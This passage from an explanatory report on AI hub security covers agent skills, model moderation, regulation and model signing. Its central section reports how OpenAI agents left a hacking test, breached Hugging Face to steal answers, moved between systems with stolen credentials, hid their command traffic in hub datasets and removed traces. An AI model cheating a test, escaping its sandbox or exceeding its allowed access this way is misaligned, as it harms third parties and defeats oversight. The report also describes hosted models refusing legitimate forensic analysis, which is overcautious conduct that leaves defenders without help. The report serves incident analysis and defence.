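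Skills also share one agent, which makes it hard to enforce separate permissions for each skill. If the agent may send email for one skill, another skill can include instructions to send email too. The agent could run each skill in a separate session with its own permissions, but people like OpenClaw largely because it combines file access, commands and online services in one task.

Skills lose the most usefulness when their sensitive access is restricted. One of the clean skills in the May data uses another application's login to copy meeting notes to the user's disk, and another reads health data from a fitness tracker. Both would be useless without that access. Requiring confirmations also causes problems, because an agent that works overnight has to stop and wait for an answer, and people who see thirty requests a day soon approve them without looking.

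Limits on what an agent can do would not have stopped all five of the skills Unit 42 described either. They could have kept the agent from running the malware in the TradingView skills and omnicogg, though an agent that can't run a command may still ask its owner to paste it into the Terminal. Requiring confirmation before each payment would have given letssendit's users a chance to refuse. But limits would not have stopped money-radar, which needed only permission to read one website and give advice.

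Even so, permission limits have an advantage over stricter screening because they reduce openness very little. Anyone could still publish a skill without approval, and the inconvenience would fall mainly on users who want an agent with broad access. OpenClaw could turn on its sandbox by default and require explicit permission for a few especially dangerous actions, such as running downloaded programs, reading another skill's credentials and spending money. Snyk found that 8.7% of ClawHub's skills have direct access to money, so requiring confirmation for payments would not affect most skills. SkillSpector's most common warning, on about one skill in seven, is for access beyond what the skill needs, and many of those skills could probably work with less.

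## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an uploaded dataset gave intruders control of machines inside Hugging Face, whereas malicious uploads usually harm the people who download them. The intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI that had left a test environment. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host its solutions. The company believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the answers, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

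### Why a hub opens strangers' files

A dataset's page on Hugging Face can show the dataset's first rows as a table, so visitors can see what it contains without downloading it. The hub also converts datasets to other formats and lets people search inside them. Programs called workers do this automatically by reading a dataset's settings, opening the files the settings point to and saving the result.

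To do this job, a worker needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys for storage and databases. It opens a stranger's file in the same place where it keeps these credentials, so a flaw in the code that reads the file can expose them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that the agents started with no network connection to Hugging Face's internal machines and no credentials for them. The agents controlled only the contents of a dataset that a worker would open.

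Other services on a hub carry the same risk. The conversion bot that HiddenLayer exploited also opened users' files, and any scanner that loads a model to see what it does must open them too. Adding a scanner can therefore give attackers another way in, unless the hub isolates the scanner from everything else.

A hub could avoid the problem by only storing files. But people would then have to download a large dataset to find out whether it was useful, and outsiders would find it harder to spot bad datasets.

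### The two weaknesses

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from logs, some of which it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face's animated replay gives the total as 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Setting up a base and a way to send commands |
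| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and taking over machines |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

OpenAI reported in August that on July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The accounts had permission to publish. An intruder with a real user's credentials can pass as that user, and so could get around limits on who may upload. Hugging Face scans uploads for exposed secrets, but someone still has to revoke the ones it finds.

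The next day, an agent published a dataset that exploited the first weakness. The dataset used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers, which allows a file to keep its data in a separate file on the same disk. The agent's files pointed to locations on the worker's disk, and the worker returned the contents as if they were the beginning of the dataset. The agents obtained the worker's passwords and keys this way, along with its program code, from which they learned how it handled a dataset's settings.

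The agents had already tried to make the worker fetch data from forbidden web addresses, but Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses had blocked every attempt. The list applied only to downloads, not to files already on the worker's disk.

The second weakness let the agents run their own code. One setting was supposed to contain a number, but the worker also accepted a template, which is a short text containing instructions to evaluate. The worker evaluated this template without the restrictions that llama.cpp places on chat templates.

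Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described both weaknesses as ways to run code. The company corrected this on July 27 in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which explained that the first weakness had only leaked files. The leak was still serious because the files contained working credentials. A malware scanner would also have had little to find in a dataset that exploited this weakness, because the dataset needed only a reference to a file and no harmful program.

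### From one worker to several clusters

July 11 was a Saturday. By that evening, the agents had used credentials from the worker and its machine to gain full control of the machine, and over the next three hours they moved much further. Most of this required no new software flaw. They read a key or password in one system and used it to enter another:

1. Six minutes after taking over the machine, they logged into the dataset service's internal database with a password that never expired.
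2. They read a store of secrets that held 136 keys.
3. One of these keys let them add devices to the company's private network. They did this 181 times during the intrusion. The key was reusable, and Tailscale, which supplies the network software, wrote that such a long-lived key "didn't need to exist".
4. Another belonged to a connector, an internal service that gives access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that software manages together). Many clusters accepted the same credential and treated its holder as an administrator. The agents gained administrator access to two of them within one second.

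It is unclear how many clusters the agents entered. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions several. Delinea, which sells access-management software, concludes from the timeline that they reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a program with high privileges in another.

The agents also used the hub to control the dataset workers they had taken over. Every five seconds, a script on these workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. This communication is hard to notice because traffic between a dataset worker and a dataset looks normal.

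Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. Several tools produced warnings, and an AI-based system correctly connected them, but it didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call the staff on duty. The team later identified the dataset workers as the way in and cut off their access. The last recorded action was on Monday, July 13, about two and a half days after the agents first got inside.

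The total of 17,613 actions overstates the size of the intrusion. Many of the actions came before the agents entered Hugging Face, and most led nowhere. Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached the company's internal systems. The volume still mattered because the few successful steps were hidden among thousands of failures.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read the dataset service's database, including records of searches, but the company found no sign that they changed it or copied it in bulk. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, reports that they also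 searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

They never reached the hub's main database. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written soon after the first disclosures, said they had reached Hugging Face's "production database", but the later timeline shows that this was the dataset service's smaller database. The main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and two attempts to connect failed. Other access rules blocked every attempt to change the company's cloud systems.

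The two companies' accounts differ on what the agents accessed with forged identity tokens. The agents had stolen a signing key, which let them create valid tokens of their own. According to Delinea's reading of the timeline, Hugging Face saw the agents use these tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. That file may belong to one of the five datasets, so the total could still be correct, but the forged tokens seem to have given the agents access to more than Hugging Face first saw.

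Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its published software packages also matched their expected digital fingerprints. However, the agents did store commands and stolen data in public datasets on the hub. OpenAI says they "repurposed" one existing dataset for this, but does not say whose it was. The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version. The proposal was closed, and the change never became part of any release.

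The finding rests mostly on Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI's report and the 80,000 scripts that outside researchers decoded add many details about the attack, but mainly show what the agents tried to do, and neither is an independent check of 3 million models.

### If the intruders had altered popular models

The agents were looking for test answers. An intruder who wanted to harm users and gained the ability to change files on the hub could have done much more. What follows is hypothetical.

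Such an intruder could have replaced a popular model's custom code, changed its chat template or put a malicious pickle file in an old repository. Safetensors would have kept code out of the weights, but it would not have stopped the intruder from changing the weights themselves, for example so that a coding model suggested insecure programs. Scanners that search for malicious code would not have detected this change, and the model's trust signals would have stayed the same.

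Because trust is concentrated, even a short attack could have reached many machines. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages over 7 million downloads a day. At that rate, programs would download it about 210,000 times in 42 minutes, which is how long attackers controlled PyTorch Lightning in April, although many of those requests come from the same automated systems.

Pinning a version would help against an intruder who added a new one, but not necessarily against an intruder who controlled the servers and could alter the pinned files. To detect that change, the user's software would have to calculate the files' fingerprint itself and compare it with one saved earlier. A publisher's signature could also reveal the change if the publisher kept the signing key off the hub.

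It isn't known whether the agents could have gone this far. The protections around the main database and the software release process make it less likely. But the stolen signing key adds to the concern, because a forged token that can open another user's private file might, under looser rules, also let someone change that user's models.

### How the repairs limit a bad upload

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses within days, then made broader changes to what an intruder could do after getting in:

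| Problem | Repair | Effect on a future attack |
|---|---|---|
| Workers read local files and ran templates | Hugging Face closed both paths | The same dataset no longer works |
| A worker could obtain its machine's cloud credentials | Hugging Face blocked this for all such programs | Code inside a worker has fewer ways to take over the machine |
| One credential opened many clusters | Hugging Face shut down the connector and began rebuilding it | With a narrower credential for each cluster, a theft in one would not open the others |
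| Stolen keys kept working | Hugging Face replaced its infrastructure's keys and moved more programs to temporary credentials | Copied keys become useless |
| Intruders might have left hidden access | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and one core cluster | The intruders can't return through programs they left behind |
| A serious alert did not reach the staff on duty | Alerts now reach someone within minutes, on any day | Intruders have less time |

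The outside researchers showed why replacing the keys mattered. The agents had used a link-shortening service to move programs and data around, and the links contained Hugging Face keys and other sensitive information. The links were still public in September, more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it had revoked all the keys in July. It could not revoke other leaked information, such as details of its internal network.

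Closing the two weaknesses was necessary, but it is probably the least durable repair, because software that reads many complicated formats will have other flaws. OpenAI's agents had already found a third flaw, another HDF5 trick that made a worker return a small piece of its memory.

Limits on access are more dependable because they work even when nobody has discovered the flaw. In July, they protected the main database without anyone having to recognise the attack. Rapid7, another security company, recommends giving processing workers as little access as possible and separating them from surrounding systems. Delinea and Tailscale stand to gain from this advice because they sell products that limit or replace long-lived credentials, but Hugging Face's account supports it.

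A hub could go further and give its workers no lasting credentials. One program would hand the worker a single file, and another would collect the finished preview. The worker would run in an isolated environment without internet access, which the hub would delete afterwards. A malicious dataset could then do little more than spoil its own preview. This would take more computing power and engineering work, and some datasets that depend on outside files might lose their previews.

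None of this restricts who may publish, and people could still download a dataset that has no preview. That is a much better tradeoff than reviewing every upload by hand, at least for protecting the hub itself. Isolating the workers does not protect someone who downloads a malicious file and opens it on their own computer.

### Why investigators switched to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had too many records to examine by hand, so its investigators used language models. They first tried commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. noze, citing the timeline, names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and says their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as carrying one out.

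The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attack data, including live passwords, stayed there. The model helped them decode the agents' disguised scripts, reconstruct the order of events and list the stolen credentials. A simple search of the logs had found only about a quarter of the secrets they eventually recovered. Hugging Face said the AI-assisted analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days.

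The security team had already contained the intrusion when it used GLM-5.2 for its review, as EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) makes clear. Some news coverage gave the model too much credit. The headline of Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), for example, suggests that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack.

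Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, while the defenders had to work with the safeguards on. An open-weight model gave them an alternative that no provider could block. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends that organisations, whatever their view of open models, test their tools on real attack material before an emergency and keep a model they can run themselves.

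There is a case for using open models in defence, but it is narrower than Willison's description suggests. Commercial providers could solve much of the same problem by giving approved investigators access with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company also has the hardware and expertise to run a large model, which many smaller organisations lack, and its business depends on people using open models.

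One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Criminals can run GLM-5.2 too, and nobody can take it away from them. The attacking models in July were OpenAI's, so the case provides no evidence about how much damage an open model could do in the same position. Hugging Face also didn't publish a comparison of GLM-5.2's work with that of a commercial model whose provider had allowed the requests.

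## Which models a platform should refuse to host

Scanners, pinning and isolated workers protect the people who download files and the hub that stores them. They do nothing about a model that works exactly as its page describes and helps its user harm somebody else. A language model that writes ransomware on request contains no malware itself, and a file that teaches an image generator to draw a particular woman naked can be perfectly valid safetensors. (An upload can be dangerous in both ways, if an attacker hides malware in an uncensored model.)

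The models in this section can harm people other than the user who downloads them, unlike booby-trapped files, which hardly anyone defends because they harm the downloader. The user wants the model, and the victim may never have heard of the hub, so warning users doesn't help. The hub has to rely on moderation, meaning its rules on what people may publish and its decisions to label, restrict or remove uploads.

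Models are harder to moderate than photos or videos. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that a model can both contain objectionable content and be an open-ended tool. One of its cases is GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber trained on posts from an internet forum known for racist abuse and published on Hugging Face in 2022. The model wrote new offensive posts on request, so moderators could not solve the problem by deleting individual posts. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads.

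### Uncensored models and the ban on hacking tools

An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of them in July, or roughly one in 450 of its models, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, a news site about AI policy.

The count of 6,500 includes only models whose publishers had tagged them as uncensored or with a similar term. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, tried to find the others by following links between models and the datasets used to train them. One of its examples was built from a base model that never had safeguards. Researchers routinely use base models like this, so a ban on every model that doesn't refuse harmful requests would affect far more than those 6,500.

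Hugging Face's content policy doesn't mention uncensored models. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that tries to transmit or generate malicious code. The first ban depends on what the content was designed for, and someone who alters a model to answer everything hasn't necessarily designed it for break-ins. The ban on malicious code could cover more models, but read literally, it might cover any good coding model that a user can trick into writing a virus.

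In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. A different publisher described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity and said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. If that description is accurate, this model seems to break the policy at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. When Stokel-Walker asked, the company did not explain why it had treated the models differently.

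A model's advertised purpose is a poor guide by itself to whether a platform should host it. "Offensive security" is also a legitimate profession, in which companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. And if a hub removes models because of their names, publishers can rename them without changing what they do.

GitHub has faced this problem for longer, because security researchers publish working attack code there. It allows such dual-use material and makes its rare restrictions temporary where it can. It also tries to contact the project's owners and lets them appeal. A hub could reasonably copy this policy, though it works best when the danger is temporary. Attack code becomes less useful once people install the fix for the flaw, while an uncensored model stays useful until a better one replaces it.

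### Tools for making fake nude images

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user who had published more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The tools were LoRAs, small files that adapt a larger image model to produce something specific, in this case a real person's likeness. Their file names showed that the publisher meant them for a model that mainly generates pornography, and none had an age restriction.

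These tools are much easier to judge than uncensored language models. Each has an identifiable victim and an obvious purpose, and it is hard to think of research that needs one. Hugging Face already forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. The company had removed some similar tools after investigations in 2025, but Transformer found many others still available. Most users from Transformer's earlier investigation also seemed to have kept their accounts.

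People can also make such images in Spaces, without downloading a model. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the results for explicit content, and none checked what users asked for. They also tested nine leading image-editing models with an AI-generated photo, and seven undressed the person in it.

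To learn what people request, the team set up image-editing Spaces of its own, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In one week it collected 1,081 different requests:

- 73% were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
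- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so celebrities were a small minority of the targets.

The 73% may be too high for image editors in general. People whose requests other tools have refused have more reason to try an unfamiliar editor than people with ordinary tasks, who can use a well-known one. The figure also depends on a language model's classification of the requests, although the team checked a sample. Even if the true share were a quarter of that, it would still be a serious problem for a service that runs these tools itself.

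Two days after AI Forensics published the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Her letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published, cites press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards. The company had also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

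Hugging Face could require a filter only in public Spaces that edit photos of people, and supply the code for it. One filter for all 1.5 million Spaces may well be impractical, since each is a separate program. A few Spaces already use a free checker that blocks explicit images. This narrower rule would inconvenience honest developers of image editors, and the filter would flag some legitimate art, but the rule would not restrict who may publish.

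Victims also need a private way to report models. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That suits a complaint about a broken model, but a woman who reports a tool for making fake nudes of her would also be drawing attention to it.

### How much misuse a hub makes easier

Critics of uncensored models argue mainly that hosting them saves criminals effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is another matter. Critics also say the models are becoming more capable, and there is good evidence for this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. For open models released between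 January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, the model managed to write attack code for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

A success rate of one in eight is useful to an attacker who can run the model repeatedly. However, the flaws were already known, and people who keep their browsers up to date are usually protected against them. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM. For a hub deciding what to host, the main limitation is that neither test measured how much an attacker gains from finding an already altered copy instead of altering the original.

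That gain probably depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 160 gigabytes, several times what a home graphics card can hold. A criminal group that can rent the machines to run it can probably also find someone to alter it. A beginner with a laptop benefits more from an already altered copy, but can run only small models, which are worse at hacking.

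Tools for making fake nudes are already capable enough to do harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, most of them on Civitai, a hub for image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Not every download led to a sexual image, but the number of downloads suggests that many people use such tools when somebody else has done the technical work.

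### Research, security work and copies elsewhere

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine." Some people have harmless reasons to want one. Novelists write about crimes, doctors ask about drug overdoses, and researchers need altered models to study how safeguards fail. But Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn" about the results.

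The best-known example of legitimate security work is Hugging Face's own investigation in July. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The Stack does not mention any altered safeguards in GLM-5.2, so the case is weak evidence about whether investigators need uncensored models. People paid to test a company's defences may need such a model, because they have to write attacks as well as analyse them. They could register with the publisher before downloading it.

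Defenders also argue that removing a model from one hub is pointless because people can make or find it elsewhere. Civitai's experience partly supports them. After payment processors pressured Civitai, it banned models that imitate real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in July 2025. But that is far fewer than the 35,000 counted in *Deepfakes on Demand*. The two counts used different methods, so they don't give an exact share, but a large part of the collection may never have moved.

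The argument that removed models will just be hosted elsewhere is also weak when the other host is Hugging Face. A small site can fairly say that its removals will change little, but Hugging Face, the largest hub, offers free storage, search and an audience of millions. If both hubs had refused the models, the publishers would have had to use a less convenient site, and fewer casual users would have found the models.

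The argument is stronger for uncensored language models. Anyone with the right skills can alter an open model as soon as the developer releases it, and one person's copy works as well as another's. Removing all 6,500 would mostly affect people who can't make their own, including beginners with criminal plans but also ordinary users who dislike being lectured by a chatbot.

### Removal, gates, labels and developers' limits

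Gorwa and Veale describe several practices that platforms have developed, including licences that forbid certain uses, limits on access, and automated moderation. They consider these important but limited. The main options for a hub compare as follows:

| Measure | What it achieves | Main weakness | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Stops downloads and links at once | Copies survive elsewhere, and publishers can upload again | High if the rule is vague, low for tools with one harmful purpose |
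| Gated access | Deters casual users and can leave a record of who downloaded | The publisher usually sets the conditions | Moderate, because unattended programs and anonymous users lose access |
| Labels and lower ranking | Keep people from coming across a model by accident | Someone who wants the model can still find it | Very low |
| Limits by the developer | Apply to every copy, on every hub | Only developers can apply them, and users can sometimes undo them | None for publishers, but users get a less capable or later model |

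Gated access requires people to accept conditions or share their contact details before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, the publisher controls the gate and can approve everyone automatically. The altered GLM-5.3 that stayed online had such a gate, and its publisher also advertised that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A gate offers little protection when the person running it wants as many users as possible. It would offer more if the hub set the conditions for high-risk models, such as a verified identity and a stated purpose. Even then, an approved user could upload a copy under another name, so the hub would also have to search for duplicates.

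Hugging Face has long preferred milder measures over removing models. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag and a way to flag content, as well as the company's support for responsible-use licences, which forbid certain harmful uses of a model. Criminals will ignore such a licence, but it gives the hub a clear reason to remove a copy whose publisher openly breaks it. GLM-5.3, however, has an MIT licence, which allows almost any change.

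Hugging Face can also lower an upload's position in its listings, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*. This seems well suited to uncensored language models, because researchers could still find them by name but the hub would no longer recommend them to people who are only browsing.

Developers can do more than any hub, because their decisions affect every copy. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model for two weeks. That gives defenders some time to prepare, but the protection ends on the day of release. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

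Moonshot's method has an important advantage over training a model to refuse. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned, although people could try to teach it. By November 11, Stokel-Walker had found a version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face that its publisher called unrestricted. But the limit removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33% on the same test. A model that learns to program well apparently also learns much of what it needs for hacking.

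A hub could reasonably treat the two kinds of upload differently. It should remove tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, search for copies and ban publishers who keep uploading them. These removals would barely reduce openness. It could keep general uncensored models but leave them out of rankings, and decide for itself who can download the most capable ones. Hugging Face already has a clear enough policy on models that publishers promote for writing ransomware or breaking into other people's systems, and only has to enforce it consistently. ClawHub has to make similar decisions about skills that help users harm others.

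### What the law asks of hosts

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act sets the basic rules. A host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if the host doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. Under this system, called notice and action, the host must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. It must also tell uploaders why it removed or restricted their material. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything it stores.

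Hosts must also enforce their own rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Removing one model marketed for attacks while leaving similar ones online without explanation is hard to reconcile with this duty. Larger platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions and suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content. Hugging Face earns far too much to qualify for the small-company exemption.

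Most of these duties depend on whether the content is illegal under some other law, and an uncensored language model usually isn't. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for hacking, but only if the distributor intends the programs to be used to commit a crime. A model that answers every kind of question hardly fits that description, though one that its publisher promotes for making ransomware might. A court would still have to establish the publisher's intent.

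The EU AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider that develops a model and puts it on the market, not on a site that only stores the files. Developers of open models have fewer documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act also doesn't cover most people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as a new provider only if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

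The law on sexual images is stricter and changing quickly. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce fake sexually explicit images of people and publish them without consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that on June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to create such images. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. It was due to apply from December 2, 2026, but as of July the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, still had to adopt it formally.

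If the ban applies as planned, it will probably affect Spaces more than downloadable files. A Space that undresses people in photos is a complete AI system, and most of those in the audit had no safeguards. A LoRA does nothing until somebody combines it with an image model and other software, so its publisher could argue that it isn't a system. The ban targets the developers and users of these systems, so it is unclear how far a hub is responsible when it runs a stranger's Space on its own machines. A free licence would be no defence, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover banned practices.

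In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including fake ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This would apply to a sample picture on a model's page but probably not to the model itself. Transformer noted in June that neither the US nor the UK had a ban in force on distributing tools for making fake intimate images, though the UK had passed one that was not yet in effect. For now, an American victim may be able to get the pictures removed but still have to rely on Hugging Face's own policy to get the tool removed.

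### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

The law leaves so much to the hub that its ownership matters. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and nearly three times its 2023 valuation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether companies keep their word, lists four promises:

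- Hugging Face will remain an open platform for everyone who works with AI.
- Anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
- The platform will continue to support other companies' chips.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or run models through it.

Three of these are in a document Nvidia filed with the US financial regulator. The last, about Nvidia's hardware, comes only from Huang's own announcement.

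The main objection to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face concerns competition. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the platform's neutrality to be the central issue in the American and European reviews. Nvidia could hurt rivals without banning anyone from the platform, for example by making models run more smoothly on its own chips.

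Moderation adds another conflict of interest. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. As the owner, Nvidia would also decide when a competitor's model is too dangerous to host or should rank lower. The existing rules would give it wide discretion. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* points out that Hugging Face reserves the right to act against new risks that its policy doesn't list. Nvidia might also remove too little, because it sells chips for running open models and benefits when more models are available.

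None of the four promises deals with moderation. Read literally, the promise on uploading would protect even the fake-nude tools, though Nvidia almost certainly did not intend that. Huang said Nvidia's engineering could improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but gave no details.

The deal had not closed by early December. Huang left Nvidia in mid-November, which raised doubts about the promises because he had been their most prominent advocate. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's board then reinstated Huang as chief executive, and he returned on December 1. The companies still expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close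 for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Regulators could use the review to ask for commitments on moderation as well as chips. Nvidia could agree to publish its reason for removing each model and to let an outside body hear appeals. This would not help someone who uploads a fake-nude tool, but it would let rival developers find out whether Nvidia had removed their models for safety or business reasons.

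## Verifying publishers and signing models

Hugging Face puts a "Verified" badge on some organisations' pages. In abdusahmbzuai's forum thread *Organization Verification*, a staff member explained that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and that the badge shows "the org is who they claim they are". It is not a judgement about the organisation's files. Martinomics, for example, has the badge but only one team member and no public models.

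According to the thread, an organisation can get the badge by entering its web domain if its members have email addresses at that domain. Staff have also verified organisations by hand, and users complained of getting stuck at "pending verification". GitHub's similar badge also requires an organisation to prove that it owns its domain, according to *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*.

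One user in the thread had found strangers using their company's name and logos, and asked how the impostor had passed verification. The impostor's account had no badge, which meant it had not been verified. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* pointed out that people easily overlook a missing badge. At the time, a program downloading a model could not check whether its publisher was verified.

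### Employees who joined a fake organisation

MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2023 exercise (case AML.CS0027) by a security researcher known as threlfall_hax. The researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation under a company's name. Employees found the page, took it for their employer's official account and joined. They then uploaded private models, which the researcher, as the account's owner, could read and replace.

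The researcher put a remote-control program in a Lambda layer of one of these models and uploaded the model again. The model still worked normally, but when someone loaded it, the researcher gained access to the company's systems and searched them for passwords and keys. The victims had no reason to suspect the model, because it came from a colleague.

In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), the same researcher, 5stars217, calls this the most effective way they had found to get malicious models in front of people. The owner of a fake organisation can also invite employees by email, and the invitation looks official because Hugging Face sends it.

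A badge for the real company might not have prevented this, since the employees joined an organisation that had no badge. 5stars217 suggests stricter checks on who may create an organisation, such as requiring an email address at a matching domain. That would probably have stopped the attack, but it would exclude hobby groups and informal research teams that have no domain if it applied to everyone. A hub could instead warn people with a company email address before they join an organisation that has not confirmed that company's domain. This would cause honest groups almost no inconvenience, though it would miss employees who use a private address.

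### How model signing works

Verification applies to an account, so users still have to trust the hub to deliver the files that the account's owner uploaded. Model signing lets them check the files themselves. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. With Sigstore, a free signing system that the standard supports, the process works like this:

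1. The publisher's software calculates a digest of every file. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
2. The software writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to this identity for a short time, so the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal.
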